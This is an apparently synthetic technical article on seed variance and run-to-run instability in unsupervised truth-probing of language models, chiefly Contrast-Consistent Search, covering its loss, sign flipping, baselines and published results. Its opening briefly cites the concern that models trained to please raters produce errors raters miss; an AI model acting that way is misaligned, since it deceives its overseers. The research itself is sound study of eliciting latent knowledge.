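# Seed variance and run-to-run instability in unsupervised methods for finding what a language model takes to be true

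## How the methods work and how a run is scored

A language model turns text into activations, which are long lists of numbers, with one list for each token (a word or word fragment) at each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on these numbers to detect some property of the text. To detect truth, researchers ordinarily train the probe on statements with known answers. Unsupervised methods instead search the activations of unlabelled statements for a pattern that truth should produce, and several of them start the search at a random point. Two runs on the same data that differ only in that starting point can produce different classifiers, of which perhaps one tracks truth. The number that fixes a program's random choices is called the seed, and the spread of results over such runs is called the seed variance.

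The argument for using no labels is that people may be unable to supply correct ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe two ways training can make a model's output less truthful. A model that learns to imitate people repeats their misconceptions, and a model that learns to please human raters can produce errors the raters do not catch. Better labelling helps only where people know the answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a small example of a task where people do not. Five annotators, asked which of two blog posts a man had written, were right about 60% of the time, while a model with access to correct labels reached 80%. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that using labels also assumes the model holds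 true whatever its labellers hold true.

### CCS on a single question

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2022, and most later work repeats, criticises or amends it. It is still in use. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied it with the original loss to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

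CCS uses contrast pairs, each made of the same question with two opposite answers. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two texts is true and the other false, and CCS uses that fact without using labels that show which is which. For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative".

The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each, in one chosen layer, as φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The model's weights stay fixed.

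The two lists of numbers differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; and one text is true and the other false. A probe that picked up the ending would give probability 1 to every "Yes" text and probability 0 to every "No" text. As the formulas below show, that earns a perfect score on the CCS objective, and the resulting classifier answers "Yes" to every question. It is a degenerate solution. To block it, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. They average φ over all the "Yes" texts, subtract that average (μ⁺) from each of them, and do the same with the "No" texts and their average (μ⁻):

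φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Both groups are now centred at zero and no longer form two clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, which matters less. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues divide by each group's standard deviation and caution that normalisation only partly removes the yes/no difference.

The probe then maps each normalised list to a number between 0 and 1:

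p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The direction of θ is the candidate truth direction. The search sets θ and b without labels.

The objective has two terms. If p(x) really were the probability that x is true, the probabilities of the two halves of a contrast pair would add up to one, so the consistency term penalises any departure from that:

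L(consistency) = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

A probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies this perfectly and carries no information. The confidence term therefore requires that at least one half of the pair get a probability near zero:

L(confidence) = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, averaged over all contrast pairs. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the pair contributes 0.05. Neither term is enough alone. A probe stuck at 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 on every pair, but its confidence term is 0.25. A probe that gives 0 to both halves has a confidence term of 0, but its consistency term is 1, the highest possible.

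The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so the loss lacks the symmetry around 0.5 that one would expect. Among probes that output the same number for every input, the one with the lowest loss outputs 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and Schouten and Bloem also use this version.

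Schouten and Bloem also found that the confidence term does more than its inventors intended. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, with thirty seeds per setting. On three datasets of simple true and false statements, accuracy was 99 to 100% with the full loss, 96 to 100% with the confidence term alone and 64 to 70% with the consistency term alone. Fixing the length of θ and removing directions along which the training data do not vary also guards against the empty solution, but it did not make up for the missing confidence term. Their explanation is that a probe of fixed length can give confident answers only along directions where the activations spread widely, so the term steers the search towards prominent features. With contrast pairs, truth is often one of these features.

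To answer a question after training, the method averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

p̃ = ½ (p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻))

For the cats, the average is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. The original experiments started from a random θ of unit length and ran gradient descent on the loss for 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues did this ten times per setting and kept the run with the lowest loss.

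### Simpler methods and the labelled ceiling

Two other methods work on the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), one for each question, instead of probabilities. The reasoning is that the halves of a contrast pair are nearly the same text, so once normalisation has removed the effect of the ending, the difference should mainly reflect truth. CRC-TPC, also from Burns and colleagues, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component) and splits the questions at zero along it. Farquhar and colleagues add k-means with two clusters, which places two centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

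The ceiling is a logistic regression probe trained with the correct labels on the activations of both halves of each pair. If this probe does badly, the activations do not hold the answer in a linearly readable form, so a failed CCS run on the same data is not evidence about seeds. Burns and colleagues report average accuracies across five models of 83.7% for the ceiling, 71.2% for CCS and 70.1% for CRC-TPC. They measure the ceiling on held-out questions, while Farquhar and colleagues measure it on the training questions, which tends to make it higher.

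### What varies by chance and what the researcher sets

The random starting weights are only one source of chance in a CCS result. Burns and colleagues also drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset and split them at random into 600 for training and 400 for testing (COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, has only 500 examples, which leaves 200 for testing). Farquhar and colleagues' 50 CCS runs per setting differ only in their starting weights. They fed the probe the whole training set at every step, so the order of the data had no effect.

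If each seed also draws a new test set, some of the variation between runs is ordinary sampling error. A classifier that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on 400 questions, so its score would move by several points from test set to test set even if the classifier stayed the same. A spread of twenty points over such runs is a sign that the search has found different directions, but sampling error alone could explain a spread of two.

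Researchers also choose other settings, including the prompt wording and which token and layer to read, and a seed variance measured under one combination may not hold for another. Burns and colleagues wrote between 8 and 13 versions of the prompt for each dataset, while Farquhar and colleagues mostly used one. Schouten and Bloem compared the answer word with the full stop after it, while Burns and colleagues read the last token. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b.

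### Which side is "true"

The trained probe sorts the questions into two groups, but training does not determine which group has the answer "Yes". Replacing θ with −θ and b with −b changes every probability p to 1 − p. This leaves the consistency term unchanged and, with the symmetric confidence term, the whole loss as well. A probe that is right on every question therefore has the same loss as its sign-flipped version, which is wrong on every question.

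Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which of the probe's two groups to call true. They computed the accuracy under both labellings and reported the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call it truth-disambiguation. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, which they offer as possible in principle. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group that receives "A and B" is therefore the false one. This method requires a model that can evaluate conjunctions, and the reported accuracies do not rely on it.

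Taking the better labelling turns an accuracy a into 50% + |a − 50%|, so a probe that answers 10% of the questions correctly is reported as 90% accurate. This also raises the expected score for random guessing above 50%. Random guesses on 400 questions have an accuracy that is, on average, two points above or below 50%, and because accuracies below 50% are flipped, the expected score is 52%. For n questions, the expected gain is 1/√(2πn), which gives an expected score of nearly 53% on the 200 test questions of COPA. One random guesser in twenty would score 55% or more on 400 questions.

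Those corrections are small, but they can have a large effect on the spread. If a method's runs end at 90% half of the time and at 10% the other half, the raw results average 50% with a standard deviation of 40 points. After the flip, every run scores 90%, so the standard deviation is zero.

Whether the flip is fair depends on what one wants from the method. Runs with the correct sign and runs with the reversed sign divide the questions the same way, and if that division is accurate, very little outside information is needed to tell which side is true. For a probe that is right nine times in ten, a majority vote over three labelled questions gives the correct sign with 97% probability. For a probe that is right six times in ten, the probability is only 65%. So the flip is nearly harmless for strong probes but overstates the performance of weak ones. It also doesn't help someone who has no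 labels and no working substitute for them.

Scoring a run by the better of its two labellings can also hide an effect. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes would reproduce a character's deliberate mistakes on one topic, which made up half of the questions. They used only the other half to fix the sign, because a flip over the whole set might have turned the mistakes into correct answers. Schouten and Bloem evidently did not apply the rule to their test questions, since they list a median accuracy of 47% for COPA at the full stop, and the better of two labellings can never score below 50%. Their weak results are therefore not quite comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

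### What an untrained probe scores

A probe with random, untrained weights is a more demanding baseline than a coin flip because its answers still depend on the text, through the real activations it projects onto some direction. Burns and colleagues did not measure this baseline in 2022, but experiments in early 2023 did, using UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a general model trained only to predict text. The random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets when scored, as is usual, with the better of the two labellings.

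Without the flip, random directions would average 50% accuracy, because each has an equally likely mirror image that gives the opposite answers. An average of 75% after the flip means that a random direction's accuracy is, on average, 25 points above or below chance. This can happen when the correct answer accounts for so much of the variation in the activations that most directions pick up some of it.

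Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, agreed that later work should compare itself with random probes and that 50% is a misleading baseline. The result didn't surprise him for UnifiedQA, or for datasets as easy as film reviews, but he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, and he recalled a narrow test of his own in which random directions had scored near chance. He also objected to calling the gain from training modest, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors from 25 in 100 to 5. Both points are sound, and they mean that the random-probe baseline has to be measured for each model and dataset, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they report random probes alongside every trained method. A run that scores 80% is much stronger evidence that training helped on a dataset where random probes score 52% than on one where they score 75%.

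### Averages over runs that fall into two groups

Papers usually summarise repeated runs by a mean and a standard deviation. This works when the runs cluster around a middle value, but CCS runs often do not. Suppose half of them pick out truth and score 100%, while the other half pick out something unrelated and score 50%. The mean is 75% and the standard deviation is 25 points, which suggests a mediocre and rather noisy method, even though no run scores near 75%. It would be more useful to report that the method works perfectly in half of its runs.

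On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem report an accuracy of 71 ± 14 over thirty seeds for CCS at the answer token. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list the lowest, median and highest accuracies for that setting as 49, 86 and 90. Half of the runs therefore reach 86% or better, and at least one does no better than chance. The two summaries may come from separate batches of runs, because for another dataset the mean (79) is below the lowest run (84). Even so, the lowest, median and highest accuracies give a much clearer picture of the runs here than the usual mean and standard deviation. Farquhar and colleagues plot the full distribution over all 50 seeds, and in several of their settings the CCS runs visibly split into two groups.

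In the original CCS paper, the figure in brackets after each accuracy is a standard deviation over prompts, not seeds. It averages 3.2 points for CCS. Burns and colleagues kept one run out of ten, so their tables don't include results from the other nine. Their significance test uses a standard error of no more than 0.8 points, based on 3,800 independent test questions. That error bears on whether the same classifiers would do as well on new questions. It doesn't measure how accuracy would vary with new random starts, however many test questions are used.

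### How much a handful of runs can establish

If each run either succeeds or fails, the main measure is the success rate, and the number of runs limits how precisely we can estimate it. Five successes in ten runs give an estimate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%. With 25 successes in 50 runs, the interval is still 37% to 63%.

A few successes in a row are weak evidence that a method is reliable. A method that fails 63% of the time will still succeed in three runs out of three with probability 0.37³, or about 5%, so three successes in three runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that fails more often than it works.

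| Runs | 95% interval for the success rate if half succeed | Highest failure rate still compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 63% |
| 5 | – | 45% |
| 10 | 24–76% | 26% |
| 30 | 33–67% | 10% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 6% |

Published studies use sample sizes like these. Wen and colleagues report three runs for their own method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search for labels that predict one another. Burns and colleagues made ten runs per setting, Schouten and Bloem thirty, and Farquhar and colleagues fifty. Even fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in seventeen. The calculation also assumes that success was defined beforehand, for example as an accuracy within five points of the labelled ceiling. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can put the success share almost anywhere between the two groups. Running fifty seeds on one set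 of film reviews measures the success rate only for that set, with one model and one prompt.

### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree about a great many questions. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each right on 60% of the items, their answers may coincide on as few as 20%: both right on that fifth, and exactly one of them right on each of the rest. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, use this case to introduce a measure they call consistency, the share of items on which two runs give the same answer, whether right or wrong. (It has no connection with the consistency term of CCS.)

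Their experiments used supervised training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on standard language tasks with correct labels and five seeds, and compared all ten pairs of runs. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet an average pair of runs gave different answers to about 5% of the items (94.78% agreement). On WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy was 68.4% with a standard deviation of 2.83 points, and average agreement was 79.09%. Independent errors would produce much lower agreement, roughly 75% on BoolQ and 57% on WiC. The study is modest, with five seeds and a single model, but its runs were all trained on the same correct labels, which helps keep their answers similar, whereas CCS trains without labels.

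Item-by-item comparison is especially important for a method that searches for truth. Two CCS runs at 75% accuracy may have found the same imperfect truth direction, or one may have found truth with some noise while the other follows a different feature that happens to match the labels three times in four. Only a comparison of their answers can distinguish these cases, since the accuracies are the same in both. The comparison needs no labels, so researchers can use it even when they can't measure accuracy. However, the sign of each probe is arbitrary, so two runs that draw the same line but label its sides differently will disagree on every item. Researchers therefore have to compute the agreement with and without flipping one run's answers and take the higher figure. This raises the agreement expected by chance above 50%, just as it does for accuracy. For example, two sets of random answers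 to 400 yes-or-no questions will appear to agree on 52% of them on average.

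## Why different starting points lead to different directions

The CCS loss makes no reference to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, satisfy the consistency structure that CCS relies on. When the activations hold two suitable features, the consistency term therefore doesn't favor either one, and the random start may determine which one CCS finds.

The starting weights affect the final direction through the confidence term, which is the square of the lower of the two probabilities in a pair. This equals the squared error the probe would have if that half were labelled "false", so gradient descent on the term pushes the probe further towards its current guess about each pair. Suppose an untrained probe gives 0.55 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.45 to "Are cats mammals? No". The term pushes the 0.45 down. If the two numbers had been swapped, it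 would push down the probability of "Yes" instead. One pair has little effect on the final direction because all pairs share the same weights. But if the starting weights line up with some feature, most of the first guesses already follow that feature, and training strengthens the pattern.

### An illustration with two features

A small calculation makes the effect precise. It is an illustration, not a published result. Take questions with two possible answers, and let t be +1 if the first answer is correct and −1 if the second is. Let s be a distractor that also equals +1 or −1. In COPA, for example, s could record which of the two answers describes the more pleasant event, since Schouten and Bloem found that the answers there often differ in sentiment as well as in truth. Both values of t and of s are equally common, and s is independent of t. The two halves of a pair, after normalisation,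 are

φ̃(x⁺) = ½(a·t·u + b·s·v)  and  φ̃(x⁻) = −½(a·t·u + b·s·v)

Here u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, and a and b are the strengths of truth and the distractor. (The letter b no longer stands for the probe's bias, which the illustration sets to zero.)

A probe with weights θ computes the score z = θ·φ̃(x⁺) for the first half and −z for the second. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero for every probe in the plane of u and v. This leaves only the confidence term, σ(−|z|)², which falls as z moves away from zero in either direction.

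Let A = a|θ·u|/2 be the size of truth's contribution to the score, and B = b|θ·v|/2 the size of the distractor's. The two contributions have the same sign on half of the questions, where |z| = A + B, and opposite signs on the other half, where |z| = |A − B|.

Suppose a run starts with A = 0.8 and B = 0.6. Where the contributions agree, the probe gives its preferred answer a probability of σ(1.4), or 0.80. Where they conflict, it gives σ(0.2), or 0.55. The confidence term is about three and a half times as steep at a score of 0.2 as at 1.4, so the questions with conflicting contributions dominate the gradient. On those questions, the probe gains confidence when A rises and B falls. Training therefore widens truth's small initial lead, shrinking B towards zero and turning θ towards u. If B starts larger than A, the reverse happens and θ turns towards v.

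The boundary between the two outcomes is the line A = B, where half of the questions have a score of exactly zero. Moving off this line makes the probe more confident on those questions, so the line is a ridge in the loss. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent idealised to infinitely small steps, moves away from the ridge on both sides and never crosses it. Up to the sign of θ, the plane therefore contains two basins, each a region of starting points that lead to the same feature. In both basins, the loss approaches zero as the weights grow.

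A run ends at truth if A is larger than B at the start. A random start has no preferred angle in the plane, so the probability of this is the share of angles that lie in the truth basin:

P(truth) = (2/π)·arctan(a/b)

A run has a 50% chance of finding truth if truth and the distractor are equally strong. The chance is about 70% if truth is twice as strong (a = 2b) and about 30% if the distractor is twice as strong (b = 2a). Even if truth is ten times as strong, about 6% of runs find the distractor. The formula also holds when the plane lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, as long as the activations vary only within the plane, because the projection of a random direction onto the plane is still equally likely to point at any angle.

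Real runs can split in a similar way. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, about half of the probes learned a fictional character's opinion instead of truth. Equal strengths would produce such a split, but the split alone doesn't show that the strengths were equal.

### A published relative of the confidence term

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a loss of almost the same kind, exp(−|z|). It proves that gradient descent on this loss produces the same sequence of classifiers as repeatedly labelling the data with the classifier's own answers and taking one training step towards those labels. The data contain a signal that determines the correct label and a spurious feature that is independent of the label. If the classifier starts with no weight on the signal, putting more weight on the spurious feature lowers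 the loss. The loss also has several local minima that use the spurious feature.

Their main theorem nevertheless shows that training removes nearly all the weight on the spurious feature if the classifier starts out fairly accurate and relies little on that feature. The theorem requires at least half of the classifier's length to lie along the signal features, and Chen and colleagues obtain such a start from labelled data in a related domain. A CCS run instead starts from a random direction, which in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any one direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature follows a bell curve, so many examples have values near zero, where a classifier that relies on the feature is unsure. A distractor with only two values has no such examples, so a probe can follow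 it and be confident about every question.

### What real activations add

Because the illustration has no noise, training never changes a probe's answers. A probe that starts in the truth basin is right on every question before training begins, and one that starts in the distractor basin is right on half of them and stays there. If truth and the distractor were equally strong, probes would average 75% both before and after training. On real data, training does raise accuracy. Some of this gain presumably comes from reducing the weight on directions that only add noise to the score.

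If truth and two independent distractors are equally strong, the same kind of calculation gives each feature a basin that holds about 22% of the random starts. The remaining 35% lie in a region where no contribution exceeds the sum of the other two. Gradient flow does not leave this region either. The probe's answer there is the majority vote of the three features, which is right on 75% of the questions. Such a run follows neither truth nor any single distractor, so a middling accuracy can be a stable end point rather than a sign of unfinished training. Jha, Besserve and Buchholz (2026), in *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport*, note that spurious peaks generally exist in a related problem, recovering independent signals from their mixtures by searching for directions along which the data look least like a bell curve.

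Truth is also harder to find when the answers are unbalanced. If the first answer is correct on 80% of the questions, the average of t is 0.6. Normalisation subtracts this average, so the common value moves from 1 to 0.4 and the rare one from −1 to −1.6. A probe along u then gives much less confident outputs on four fifths of the questions, which should favour a balanced distractor. The forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports experiments in which an unbalanced training set could prevent CCS from working. Without labels, a researcher can't be sure that the answers are balanced.

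Real features also correlate with one another, so many different directions carry information about truth. A forum post from early 2023, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this by running CCS repeatedly and forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For a probe trained on several datasets together with UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% at the second round and was still only slightly lower after twenty. Two runs can therefore end in different directions that both carry information about truth. Without the perpendicularity constraint, though, CCS seldom produced directions that far apart in these experiments. Ten seeds on a single dataset led to roughly the same direction wherever accuracy was high, if a cosine similarity of 0.4 is counted as already quite large for spaces of this size.

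Actual training takes finite steps, unlike gradient flow. Burns and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser whose first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, which they set to 0.01. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, a starting direction of length one has weights of about 0.016, so the first step is more than half as long as the starting vector. Its direction still depends on the start, but a step of that size can cross a ridge that gradient flow would not. The formula above is therefore an account of why runs split, not a prediction of the odds on real data.

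### Sums and differences

In the illustration, the two halves of a pair are exact mirror images, but in real activations they also share a great deal because both contain the same question. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) use the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) to represent what distinguishes the halves and the sum φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻) to represent what they have in common.

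The final answer depends only on the difference between the scores of a pair's two halves. The averaged probability p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid is increasing and both halves share the same bias, this happens exactly when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0. A CCS probe can therefore be accurate even if no boundary separates the true texts from the false ones. For example, if the true half of a pair scores 6 before the sigmoid and the false half scores 4, both receive probabilities near one, but the answer is still correct.

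The sum matters during training, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Scores of 1 and −1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which are 0.46 apart. Scores of 6 and 4 differ by the same amount but become 0.998 and 0.982, only 0.016 apart. CCS rewards a wide gap between the two probabilities. Fry and colleagues infer that it looks for directions along which the differences spread widely (a large σ_d², the mean squared difference) while the sums stay close to zero (a small σ_m², the mean squared sum). They wrote this trade-off as a loss of its own, for weights of length one:

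L(MD) = λ·σ_m² − (1 − λ)·σ_d²

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. One test of the idea compared directions found using this loss with those of 20 CCS probes, over five datasets and four sets of activations from 2020 and 2021 models. With λ chosen to match CCS, the average cosine similarity was 0.63, against 0.02 for random directions. The similarity among the CCS probes themselves was only 0.78, so the simpler loss comes fairly close to the agreement between CCS runs. However, choosing λ required labels.

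Agreement between CCS runs averaged 0.88 for the decoder of UnifiedQA and 0.53 for GPT-Neo, a general text model. On GPT-Neo, CCS was no more accurate than untrained probes (55% against 56%), so the runs may have disagreed because there was little for CCS to find. But directions can differ a lot without being less accurate. The top principal component of the differences had an average similarity of 0.17 with the CCS probes and was slightly more accurate (73% against 71%).

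The trade-off explains which directions CCS tends to find, but it doesn't by itself produce several basins. In the illustration the sums are zero, and the spread of the differences along a direction at angle α from u is a²cos²α + b²sin²α. If a is larger than b, this has its only peak at u (up to sign), and a search that maximises it ends there from almost any start. The confidence term has a second basin because it rewards the size of each score, with diminishing returns, instead of its square. To move from the weaker feature to the stronger one, a probe would first have to give uncertain outputs on about half of the questions. Methods that solve directly for the direction with the largest spread don't need a random start.

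### Removing each term of the loss

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each term alone, using IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews as well as the simple statements described earlier. The results on the reviews show how much the terms depend on each other. The figures are means and standard deviations over thirty seeds, in percent, again for layer 16 of Llama-2-7b.

| Training objective | IMDB | Amazon |
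|---|---|---|
| Full CCS | 87 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| Confidence term alone | 81 ± 9 | 94 ± 0 |
| Consistency term alone | 60 ± 6 | 67 ± 9 |
| Consistency term, θ of length one | 61 ± 7 | 65 ± 11 |
| Consistency term, null space removed | 63 ± 9 | 72 ± 13 |
| Consistency term, both changes | 58 ± 7 | 64 ± 9 |
| Full CCS, both changes | 87 ± 1 | 94 ± 0 |

The two changes are alternative ways to prevent the empty solution. Because the probes have no bias, that solution requires θ·φ̃ to be zero for every text. Fixing the length of θ keeps the weights from shrinking to zero, but θ could still point into the null space of the training data, the directions along which none of the training activations vary. This null space always exists when there are fewer training texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem therefore used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the data do vary,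 and trained the probe only on those. With both changes, the consistency term was still 29 points behind full CCS on IMDB.

The changes may not have helped because the consistency term sets too few conditions to determine a single direction. With the 600 training pairs of the original CCS experiments, the 1,200 activations can vary along nearly 1,200 independent directions. The consistency term requires only that each pair's sum be zero along θ, which gives about 600 conditions. Even excluding the null space, about 600 independent directions satisfy it perfectly on the training data, as does any combination of them. A run can stop at whichever of these is closest to its starting point, and most of them have little to do with truth.

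The confidence term narrows this choice by favouring directions along which the activations spread widely. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) attributes a linear probe's confidence to the length of its weights alone, which is correct for a fixed direction, since doubling θ doubles every score. If the length is fixed instead, the scores can rise only when the direction turns towards one with a wider spread. Ordinary CCS leaves the length free, but it can grow only so far in 1,000 passes over the data, and AdamW's weight decay continually shrinks it. Directions with a wide spread therefore keep their advantage, because they need shorter weights to reach the same confidence.

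Schouten and Bloem checked for a pull towards high-variance directions by measuring how much of each trained θ lay within the first few principal components of the activations. On IMDB, probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no weight there. Probes trained with the full loss had more, and those trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. A random direction in the same 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.01. This is strong evidence for the pull, although it comes from one layer of one model from 2023.

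However, high variance is not enough to identify truth. The confidence term alone can also be satisfied by giving both halves of a pair a probability near zero, so training with it can find a feature that the halves share, such as the film's genre. This is probably why runs with only the confidence term vary by nine points on IMDB while runs of full CCS don't. For Amazon reviews read at the full stop, the top principal component of the differences classifies the answers with only 53% accuracy and the second with 92%. CCS still reached 92 to 93% in every run, so the consistency term can keep CCS from converging on a direction with more variance.

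Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sums should be small relative to the overall spread along a direction. The confidence term enforces this only roughly, and it always favours high-variance directions, even when truth is not among them. If truth is the only prominent feature that differs between the halves of each contrast pair, this bias leads nearly all runs to the same direction, as on IMDB. Schouten and Bloem found that accuracy was least reliable on datasets whose contrast pairs fail to isolate a single feature. On those datasets, the same bias can strengthen whichever feature the random start favoured.

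## How often CCS finds truth on standard datasets

Schouten and Bloem report the fullest seed results for CCS without a planted distractor. They used nine datasets and read the activations at either the answer word or the full stop after it, which gave eighteen settings. In each setting, they trained thirty probes from different random starts. The activations again came from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b.

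Three of the datasets contain simple statements that compare numbers, translate Spanish words or place a city in a country. Two datasets are new here. EntailmentBank contains science statements with the premises that support them. RTE, like SNLI, contains pairs of texts labeled by whether one follows from the other.

The table gives both of Schouten and Bloem's summaries of the runs, in percent.

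| Dataset | Answer word, mean ± SD | Answer word, lowest / median / highest | Full stop, mean ± SD | Full stop, lowest / median / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
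| IMDB | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

Judging by the lowest and highest accuracies, the seed usually makes little difference to whether CCS works. In twelve of the eighteen settings, even the worst run scored above 80%, and in eleven of those twelve the best and worst runs were at most three points apart. In four others (COPA and RTE, at both tokens), no run scored above 68%. The outcome depended on the seed in the remaining two settings, SNLI at the answer word and EntailmentBank at the full stop. For EntailmentBank, at least half of the runs reached about 93%, but a single run could have scored as low as 48%.

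These counts depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Five of the nine cover simple facts or review sentiment, and CCS does well on all five. The eighteen settings are also not independent tests, because the same questions are used at both token positions.

### Where the two summaries conflict

The figures in some rows of the table can't all come from a single batch of runs. On EntailmentBank at the answer word, the mean (79) is below the lowest run (84). On IMDB at the full stop, the standard deviation is 7 points, but the highest and lowest runs are only two points apart, which would allow a standard deviation of about one. A few other rows have discrepancies of a single point, which matter little. Schouten and Bloem don't explain the discrepancies, but arithmetic suggests that the two large ones have different causes.

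A single bad run is enough to produce the IMDB figures in the table. If 29 runs score 88% and one scores 50%, the mean is 87% and the standard deviation is 7 points. If one start in thirty fails, a second batch of thirty has about a 36% chance of containing no failures. So the two IMDB summaries may both be right, and together they suggest a small failure rate that either batch alone would have estimated badly.

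EntailmentBank is harder to explain this way. If the good runs score about 86%, as in the batch with the narrow range, a mean of 79% with a standard deviation of 10 points would require about ten of the thirty runs to have fallen short by some 21 points each. But if a third of all starts failed, the chance of thirty new starts all succeeding would be about one in 190,000. Something other than the seed, such as the data split or a training setting, probably changed between the batches. The ± 10 therefore probably includes more than seed variance, and the narrow range doesn't prove that the seed has no effect.

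The SNLI figures at the answer word, a mean of 71% and a median of 86%, are only just compatible with a single batch of runs. Half of the runs would have to score about 86% and the other half average about 56%, which would mean CCS failed on SNLI about as often as it worked. If the figures come from separate batches, the proportion of failures is unknown.

### When every run does badly

On COPA at the full stop, CCS has a mean accuracy of 48% with a standard deviation of 2 points, one of the smaller ones among the harder datasets. The runs have similar accuracy because they are all close to chance. Small seed variance therefore doesn't show that a method has found truth, and someone without labels would see only that the runs look alike.

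A lack of information about the answer in the model's activations doesn't seem to fully explain why every run fails on these datasets. Schouten and Bloem also classified the questions with each of the first five principal components of the differences within contrast pairs. At the answer word, the second component was right on 71% of the COPA questions and 68% of the RTE questions, against 55% and 50% for the median CCS runs. Picking the best of five components after seeing the labels inflates these accuracies a little, but is unlikely to explain the gaps. The activations contained more information about the answer than a typical run recovered, although 71% is still far below the 99% on city locations.

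Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer case with T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from before 2023. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic, all the unsupervised methods they tested scored around chance. Logistic regression with labels solved the task, so the answer was linearly readable.

### Results from other models

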